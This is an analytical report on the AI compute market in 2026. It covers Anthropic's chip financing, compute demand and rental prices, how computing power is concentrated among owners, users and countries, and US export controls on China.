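Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, guarantees most of the loan. The debt has three parts:

| Part | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
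|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

In a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers any remaining shortfall for the A1 and A2 investors, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The B investors charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 investors, partly because they have no guarantee and partly because they are repaid last. On the $24 billion A2 loan, that difference would come to $660 million a year, so Broadcom's guarantee saves Anthropic at most that much on the loan.

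Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Investors still charge 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner, one of the five projects. Epoch AI attributes this rate partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

Anthropic and Fluidstack used several developers because each already had a site with a power connection, permits and equipment. Borrowed money helped them get around the shortage of powered buildings, because they could join projects already under way instead of waiting years for their own grid connections.

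### Is money the next limit?

Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading AI developers. The $4.5 billion of unguaranteed debt is the best evidence for that view, because its investors accepted the risk that Anthropic might fail. Anthropic's revenue had grown to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, which should make the next loan easier to get.

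But that part makes up only 13% of the TPU loan, and the rest depended on a guarantee from Broadcom, a supplier. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost about $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share each time, its guarantees could approach $600 billion before repayments reduced them, several times its current yearly revenue from AI chips. In an AI slump, Broadcom would also have to honor those guarantees just as its sales were falling. The first gigawatt shows that the structure works, but it is weak evidence that investors will fund 20 gigawatts.

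Smaller companies may already be short of money. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. Firms like these have much less cash of their own than Microsoft or Alphabet, so lenders' caution would affect them sooner.

Money looks more likely to slow the largest builders' growth after 2027 than to stop it before then. Investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. If that spending grew 70% a year and the economy 5%, the share would be almost 4% after two years and 6% after three. Epoch AI says that speeding up chip production from today's level would require dramatic economic changes. Even keeping spending growth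 at 70% would require AI revenue to rise fast enough for lenders to consider the next, much larger round of loans safe.

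## How fast is demand growing, and how does the shortage show?

By most available measures, AI developers' use of computing power is growing faster than the supply of chips. Nobody can count the shortfall, because purchases always equal sales, but unmet demand shows up in prices, waiting lists and limits on use. All three indicated a shortage for most of 2026, although some rents for newer chips fell in November.

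An estimate of a chip shortage means little unless we know the price. Suppose suppliers can make 10 million chips, and customers would buy 15 million at $30,000 each but only 10 million at $45,000. At $30,000, suppliers would be 5 million chips short and have to turn away a third of the orders, but at $45,000 they could fill every order.

Some suppliers of AI hardware respond to shortages by raising prices, while others refuse orders. In 2026 SemiAnalysis found that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, while TSMC and Nvidia had hardly raised theirs. The memory shortage therefore shows mainly in prices, and the wafer shortage in refused orders, including orders placed by Nvidia and Broadcom. Customers also book far ahead. CNAS reported in May that customers had booked all the capacity of TSMC's planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began.

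### What developers use and spend

| Measure | Growth per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | few published figures since 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | mixes price and quantity |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | mixes price and quantity |
| Tokens processed, year to spring 2026 | about 10× | ignores the size of the model |

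New chip capacity has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, more slowly than any of these.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 4× to 6× a year, with 5× as the best estimate. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The run took about 5×10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 H100s would complete in 145 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. If the trend had continued, the largest run in November 2026 would have taken about 4×10²⁷ operations. Most leading developers no longer publish enough information for outsiders to check whether it did.

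The computing used for a single training run can grow faster than world supply for years because it starts as a tiny share of that supply. At the same 40%, all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 could have done about 300 times as much computing in a year as Grok 4's training needed.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

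Spending can grow faster or more slowly than computing power. If a developer spends four times as much but pays 35% more per chip-hour, it gets about three times as many chip-hours. If it switches to chips that do more computing per dollar, its computing power grows faster than its spending.

Developers need this computing power to train models, run research experiments and serve users. The best public breakdown of this spending is Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 60% and 40%. The estimate relies on press reports of Anthropic's own projections, and the research and development figure combines training with experiments.

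The split matters because customers pay for inference, while investors pay for much of the research. A company that loses its investors' confidence can cut its experiments within weeks. Anthropic's revenue has grown several-fold since 2025, so inference may now make up a larger share.

AI developers now use some inference for their own research, and this demand can also rise very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. A year at that rate would multiply their use by about 4,000, so that growth can't continue for long.

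Customers' payments are the best evidence of demand for AI output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). It had tripled in 2024 and grown more than fourfold in 2025.

### Ten times as many tokens

Epoch AI compared token use with the world's capacity to produce tokens in May 2026. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion a second. Both figures had grown about tenfold in a year, while Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a model of fixed size grew only 3.4×.

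These counts don't directly measure unmet demand, because they include only tokens that companies processed. If use grew 10× and capacity 3.4×, companies must have processed about three times as many tokens per unit of capacity. They can do this with smaller models, better software or previously idle chips. The counts also combine the tokens a model reads with those it writes, and reading a token takes much less time.

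Epoch AI estimated potential demand if the world's software engineers used AI as much as today's heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. Together, these assumptions imply demand of 200 million to 4 billion written tokens a second.

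Whether the chips can meet that demand depends on how much text each request contains:

| Tokens read per request | Capacity (written tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The capacity figures are for the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025, if they all ran Kimi K2.6 and did no training. These racks had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They could have met the highest estimate of demand five times over if requests were short, but for the longest requests, that estimate is eight times their capacity. A shortage of computing power for coding agents is therefore plausible even if there is plenty for chatbots and search summaries.

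### The price of an ageing chip

The rent for an H100 is a useful sign of scarcity because the chip itself doesn't change. Newer chips do more computing per dollar, so the H100's rent should fall as they arrive. It did so from 2023 until late 2025 and then rose. The table gives dollars per chip-hour from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, with the middle half of the prices it collected:

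| Period | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year price range for renting an H100 rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Ibarra and colleagues estimated that a GB200 chip, which has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed, costs $1.84 an hour to own and run. A customer who rented an H100 for $2.35 therefore paid about three times as much per unit of computing power as the owner of a GB200. Part of the difference is the cloud company's profit, but a customer who could easily get GB200s would have little reason to pay so much for an H100.

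CNAS wrote in May that the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. According to SemiAnalysis' figures, that is true compared with late 2024, but one-year contracts were still cheaper in April 2026 than in the first half of 2023.

Availability can change before prices do. Cloud companies set a fixed on-demand price and seldom adjust it, so late customers may find the usual price but no chips available. SemiAnalysis' broader index, which averages prices from many cloud companies, stayed near $2.80 from July 2025 to March 2026 while on-demand H100s sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and about half had none left. The company helps arrange such rentals and sells price data, so it knows the market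 well but also earns money from it.

Rents rose partly because servers became more expensive. SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in memory costs, which led some cloud companies to delay or abandon projects. More expensive servers can push up rents even if demand for computing doesn't grow.

Later in 2026, sources gave quite different prices for the same chip. The H100's hourly rental price on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, rose 22% in a month to $3.28 in early September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Hourly prices also swing a lot within a month, so a single reading is weak evidence of the trend.

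Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, published a longer comparison in October using Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports rent increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200. iXBT's figures may instead measure how far rents stood above the level expected from normal ageing, since they run from 9% to 143%, the same range Asianet gives for that measure.

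The increase in rents came mostly after April. iXBT reports that H100 and B200 rents on Ornn first fell to about 23% below their January level, while the one-year contracts tracked by SemiAnalysis were already getting more expensive. Companies that commit for a year seem to have noticed the shortage before those that rent by the hour.

### Memory, usage limits and executives

Memory prices rose even more than rents. According to CNAS, flash memory for long-term storage more than quadrupled in price during 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected ordinary server memory in early 2026 to cost about five times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

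Users of AI products experience the shortage mainly as usage limits. Anthropic reduced how much its subscribers could use during busy hours and encouraged them to work at quieter times. Monthly subscription prices have mostly stayed the same, so companies adjust how much use a subscription includes.

Usage limits that apply only at busy hours are weaker evidence of a general shortage than limits that apply all day. Suppose a company has 80 racks, and its users need 100 at midday and 40 at night. It must restrict use at midday, but half its racks are free at night. It can use those racks for training or experiments if that work can wait until night.

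Executives have also said their companies lack computing power. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company "supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity". Like chip suppliers, AI developers have an interest in saying this, because investors may conclude that only a lack of hardware holds back their sales. Decisions that have a downside for the company are better evidence. Meta, for example, plans to keep some older data centres running longer because it can't buy new servers fast enough.

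### Orders that exceed real needs

Double ordering can make a shortage look worse than it is. Suppose ten companies each need 100 chips, but suppliers can make only 500 and fill the same share of every order. If each company orders what it needs, it gets 50. A company that expects this may order 200 to get the 100 it needs. If all ten do so, each still gets 50, but orders reach 2,000 and demand appears to be four times supply instead of twice.

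C. C. Wei said demand was three times what TSMC could make, but that figure may include orders for more than buyers need. Chinese orders for one Nvidia card may also be inflated. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that customers ordered more than 6 million, at least twice as many as Nvidia could make in 2027. Chinese buyers have a particular reason to order too many, because a change in export rules could cut them off.

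Rents are harder to inflate in this way, because customers pay for the chips they hold and typically pay a quarter of the contract's value in advance. But customers can still hoard chips, and SemiAnalysis found that those with on-demand chips refused to give them up even after prices rose, while some rented out parts of their clusters. Cloud companies also hurried to buy hardware before it became more expensive. Some of the demand in early 2026 was therefore a reaction to the shortage and could disappear when supply improves.

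Suppliers can also create demand by financing their customers. If Nvidia helps a small cloud company pay for its chips, Nvidia records a sale whether or not anyone later rents them. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a sceptical commentary, reports that in November Nvidia cut its commitments to such companies from $36 billion to $32 billion and made the rest conditional on the companies finding other finance. Waters reads this as a sign of trouble. It also means that slightly less of Nvidia's demand relies on its own support. The $32 billion is about 7% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at the latest quarterly rate, which is too little to explain the boom, though it excludes help from other suppliers, such as Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's TPUs.

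The size of the investment is a bigger concern. The five largest cloud companies were expected to invest more than $690 billion in 2026. If that equipment lasts five years, it has to bring in about $138 billion a year to recover the investment, plus enough to cover electricity and other running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year in August, and equipment bought next year will have to bring in additional revenue. The cloud companies also have other customers and use AI in their own products, so they haven't necessarily built too much, but they are counting on much more growth.

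### Cheaper models and more use

Better software could reduce the need for chips by cutting the computing each task takes. But if computing per task falls tenfold and the number of tasks grows more than tenfold, total computing use still rises.

Total use has risen so far. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Yet compute spending at the two largest independent developers has grown 3× to 4× a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Use also rose because models became more capable. People found new uses for them and often moved to larger models instead of paying less for the same performance.

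Cheap models can raise demand for older chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the cheapest suitable model that anyone can download completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Ornn argues that such downloadable models keep older Nvidia chips useful. This fits the rise in H100 and H200 rents, though Ornn sells data on those chips.

This pattern could still end. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or roughly one to six for every software engineer in the world. The same memory could run billions of agents on smaller, efficient open models. If customers decided those were good enough for most work, the number of tasks would have to grow enormously to keep all the chips in use.

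### Earlier gluts

The memory glut after the pandemic cost manufacturers more than $20 billion and led them to cut production by up to 40%, according to Tunguz. He expects new factories for flash memory, transformers and turbines to start delivering in 2027 and 2028, and warns that they could have too few customers if software revenue falls short. Investors call this the bullwhip effect, in which a small change in what final customers buy leads to larger, later swings at each supplier further up the chain.

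The one-year rent for an H100 fell 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, even though AI use kept growing. Supply had improved, and customers expected Blackwell to make older chips less valuable. High rents in 2026 therefore don't mean rents will still be high in 2028.

Some prices had begun to fall by the end of 2026. SpaceX, which rents out data centres built for Elon Musk's AI models, cut Blackwell rents for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Five weeks earlier, Musk had told investors that other companies "hounded" SpaceX for more capacity. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract rents for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November.

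These cuts are a warning, but a limited one. SpaceX offered the H200s for about $5 an hour, still more than the $4.56 that Ornn recorded in September. Anthropic has also committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's computing power through 2029, so it may prefer newer chips. Musk says that rents are falling only for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected clusters. He has an obvious interest in that claim, and no public index tracks rents for small groups and large clusters separately.

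### What would show that demand was overstated

A fall in rents doesn't by itself show that the shortage is easing. H100 rents on one-year contracts fell about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, during a boom. A much faster fall would be stronger evidence, especially if on-demand chips of every generation became easy to find at the same time. If the H100 alone got cheaper while Rubin stayed sold out, customers would probably just be moving to better hardware.

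Cancelled orders would be stronger evidence, especially if customers gave up deposits to get out of memory contracts. So would idle chips in buildings that have power, but not chips that are only waiting for power, as Microsoft's were in 2025. If AI companies raised usage limits without adding hardware or making their models more efficient, that would probably mean they had spare capacity.

AI developers' revenue will take longer to judge, but double ordering can't inflate it. In the first eight months of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew faster than their spending on compute had been growing. If their spending kept tripling each year while revenue only doubled, the ratio of spending to revenue would rise by 50% each year. Investors could cover the difference for a while, but the developers would then be buying chips ahead of customer demand.

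## Who gets the computing power?

The concentration of AI computing power differs among the companies that make the chips, the companies that own them, the developers that use them and the countries where they end up. Production is the most concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS. Use is the least concentrated, since the five best-equipped AI developers together probably had less than half of the computing power running at the end of 2025.

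| Level | Largest | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | TSMC | about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Chip design | Nvidia | about two thirds of AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 |
| Ownership | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 |
| Use | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI | probably under half at the end of 2025 |
| Country | United States | 72% since 2022 |

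A company can dominate one level of the supply chain and have little influence on the next. TSMC decides how many wafers Nvidia gets, and the three large memory makers decide how much memory it gets, but none of them has a say in who rents the finished chips.

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, and almost 4 million of them came from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

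Nvidia doesn't publish its customers' purchases, so Epoch AI estimates them from several sources. Nvidia tells investors that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate each customer's share, and Epoch AI checks those estimates against the company's capital spending. For example, analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If Meta had stayed at 11% in 2025, the share of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during a year of rapid AI building. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the figure to about 13%. It puts Microsoft at 21%, and Amazon and Google at about 9% each.

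Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing power. The rest belonged to xAI, specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and many other buyers whose shares nobody has worked out in detail.

### Users

We can't tell from a list of owners which developers have the most computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Google and Meta own many chips but use a large part of them for other things. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives these estimates of what each developer had available for research, training and inference, in millions of H100-equivalents:

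| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |
| Total | 1.5 | 6.1 | |

Epoch AI bases its OpenAI estimate on the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt can run about 690 of them. A GB200 chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, and a megawatt of these chips provides as much computing power as about 1,200 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of old and new chips matches what Nvidia sold over the same years, which gives roughly 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

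A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling. If it does, which Epoch AI thinks unlikely, the true number would be just over 1 million.

The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it relies on a competitor's claim. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. The gap may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips.

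Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's computing power by multiplying three numbers. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 69% of them were running, and DeepMind used about 46% of those. The 46% figure involves a lot of guesswork. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI computing went to its cloud business, but the cloud share includes some inference for DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI considers any DeepMind share from a third to two thirds plausible. The estimate for Meta has a similar problem, since Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

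In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating supply, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30%. The ranges are wide partly because the wait between a chip's sale and its first use is uncertain. If the wait is three months, the five developers in the table had 38% of the operating supply. A six-month wait would mean fewer working chips overall, including at Google and Meta, and would put the five developers' share at about 47%.

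So "probably under half" holds in both cases, but only narrowly in the second. The estimates also leave out the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Counting those would raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter and could bring the five companies' combined share to about half.

The five developers' share has been growing. They had about 4.2 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, while the world's running stock grew a little over threefold.

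### Why Anthropic rents from a competitor

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. After SpaceX acquired xAI and renamed it SpaceXAI, it rented the whole site to Anthropic in May 2026. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 chips of the Hopper generation and 30,000 of the Blackwell generation, or roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents. The chips stayed where they were and kept the same owner, but a different developer now uses them. Epoch AI therefore has separate columns for owner and user in its list of record-holding sites.

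Anthropic needed computing power quickly. It had planned for tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Customers were complaining about usage limits and outages. Colossus 1 was already running.

SpaceX had trouble using Colossus 1 itself. It ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin (2026), *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* also blames the mixture of chip types. Mixed chips are a bigger problem for training, where the fastest chips have to wait for the slowest, than for inference, where an operator can send separate requests to separate groups of chips.

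Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX covered Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. By the end of September the possible total had reached $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which cites Reuters. A month later it was $120.5 billion. The Russian news article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing power, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

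Anthropic's binding commitment is much smaller than the $120.5 billion maximum. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that either side can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. Anthropic could therefore leave both by the end of May. Even at the full rate, its payments from December to May would total less than $19 billion.

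Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that those chips provide as much computing power as about 280,000 H100s. At the same price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would buy roughly 940,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much computing power as it had from all its suppliers at the end of 2025.

Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.75 million H100-equivalents in late November. After the rentals to Anthropic and Google, and a smaller one to the start-up Reflection AI, SpaceXAI would have about half a million left for itself. SpaceXAI, which owns the world's largest AI data centre, may well be using less than a third of its computing power, though the real split could be quite different if Anthropic pays a different price per chip than assumed.

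No equally careful estimates exist yet for all five developers in late 2026. In May, outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, and Epoch AI estimated that this would mean roughly fourfold growth in their computing power. If the computing power in operation worldwide grew 2.6-fold over the same year, the two companies' combined share would rise from about 18% to 28%.

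### The United States and China

Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. It reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

Smuggling may explain most of the gap between the 10% figure and the earlier estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5%, because the ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the amount smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to a little over 1 million legally owned H100-equivalents gives China 8 to 9% of the world's total at the end of 2025.

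Trade statistics support the idea that smuggling is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Neither percentage includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow such rentals but restrict certain uses and customers. Chinese developers may therefore use more computing power than is located in China.

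Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap between the two countries. In early November, Epoch AI estimated that it had 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. By the end of the month, the figure had fallen to about 5.5% because Colossus 2 had grown.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 1,246 |
| H100-equivalents per kW | 0.5 | 1.2 |

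Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases these estimates partly on satellite images. Analysts judged which buildings were running by looking for moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about half of what Colossus 1 has today.

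Horinger also cost more per unit of computing: $6.4 billion in total, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Weaker chips need more buildings, electricity and cooling for the same amount of computing.

### What export controls do

American export controls limit China's supply by restricting which chips Nvidia and AMD may sell there and what memory and manufacturing equipment Chinese chipmakers can buy. After the United States tightened the rules on Nvidia's H20 in 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new computing power in China, at least by peak speed.

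Huawei can't easily fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would then have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would be roughly 99 times as large. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

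The United States has partly loosened its export controls with a rule that allows sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, to China. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make in 2026. A million H200s would increase China's stock at the end of 2025 by roughly half. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, warns that three million would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

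Supporters of these sales argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and slow the development of Chinese chips. CNAS replies that China is already spending billions on its own chips, whatever the United States allows. Huawei's memory shortage also weakens the supporters' argument, since Chinese orders alone can't fix it.

### Do shortages and dense racks favour large buyers?

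Shortages and dense racks could both make it harder for smaller companies to get computing power. Some parts of this argument have good evidence behind them, while others are only plausible:

| Possible cause | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term contracts | Suppliers have sold much of their output years ahead, and large cloud contracts often run for five years | New companies get less than they could otherwise buy |
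| Advance payment | Memory contracts include deposits, and chip renters typically pay a quarter of the contract in advance | Smaller companies can't raise the money |
| Liquid cooling | 72-chip racks need it, and many older buildings don't have it | Companies without suitable buildings drop out |
| Larger purchases | A GB200 rack costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million | Small buyers can't afford the newest chips |

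Long-term contracts are the strongest of the four. CNAS found that suppliers have often committed so much capacity that customers can't get more at any price. A company with a contract keeps its supply, while a company that comes later has to wait even if it would pay more. Contracts don't always favour the richest buyer. Google owns the most AI computing power but couldn't get all the packaging it wanted for 2026.

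The size of a rack probably matters less. Nvidia still sells eight-chip servers, and anyone can rent a few chips from a cloud company, which pays for the rack, the cooling and the building. Dense racks may therefore push ownership towards large cloud companies without having the same effect on who uses the chips.

The ownership figures only partly support this argument. The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, but much of that may come from Google's own chips, which don't need Nvidia's racks. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs grew from about 13% of the world's computing power at the end of 2024 to 19% a year later.

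For a time, Nvidia's sales even became less concentrated among its largest buyers. Earlier in 2025, four large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. In the quarter to January 2026, those four and Meta together accounted for only slightly more than half, and sales to other customers grew faster. By then, most Blackwell chips were going into 72-chip racks. If dense racks were shutting out everyone but the largest buyers, we'd expect their share to have risen. Many of the other customers are large companies too, so this doesn't show that small firms did well.

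### What limits concentration

More than half of the world's AI computing power was probably outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025, which is the best evidence against extreme concentration. Epoch AI suggests that this share went to smaller language-model developers, companies running open models, and work in areas such as image generation, biology and robotics. But some of it isn't really available to newcomers, because Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips that run their advertising businesses.

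Older chips also remain useful when new ones are scarce, which should help companies that can't buy the latest racks. But during a severe shortage, the leading AI companies compete for older chips too. Anthropic, for example, rented more than 200,000 of them at once in Colossus 1.

A developer without one enormous site can try to spread a training run across several smaller ones. SpaceX's problems with Colossus 1 suggest that this is hard when the sites have different chips and slow connections. Spreading a run also mainly helps companies that already have several large data centres, so it does little for a small developer.

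Open models do more to spread access. Epoch AI considers open models such as DeepSeek's not too far behind the leading models in quality, so a company can use a strong model without paying to train one. It still needs chips to run the model, but it can rent them in small numbers.

### Policy proposals

Most proposals from American think tanks would shift computing power between countries, not between companies. The main exception is public computing for researchers. CNAS wants Congress to increase funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power. The programme received $30 million for the 2026 fiscal year, while private companies spent about 23,000 times as much on AI.

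At March 2026 prices for one-year rentals, $30 million would pay for about 1,500 H100s for a year. Ten times that budget would pay for about 15,000, close to the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, a leading model of 2024, but still less than 1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. More funding could support a lot of academic research, but it wouldn't let universities compete with the leading developers.

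CNAS wants the United States to restrict exports to China and keep selling to allies. It argues that most exports to allies go to American companies building data centres abroad, so restricting those exports could make powered buildings the tightest limit again.

CNAS also argues that every chip sold to China means one fewer for American buyers. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin. The H200 rule requires exporters to certify that their sales won't reduce American supply, but IFP points out that the rule includes no method for checking this.

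The trade-off depends on which part is scarce. The memory in a million H200s would be enough for about 490,000 B300s, which have the computing power of 1.2 million H100s. The same number of gigabytes would be enough for Rubin chips with the computing power of about 4.3 million H100s. But Rubin needs newer memory and scarce 3 nm wafers, so cancelling a batch of H200s wouldn't free everything needed to make Rubin chips instead.

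To reduce smuggling, CNAS supports the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require companies to report suspected smuggling. CNAS also proposes allowing sales of high-bandwidth memory only to approved chip designers. This restriction should be easier to enforce than most controls because only a handful of companies buy the memory separately.

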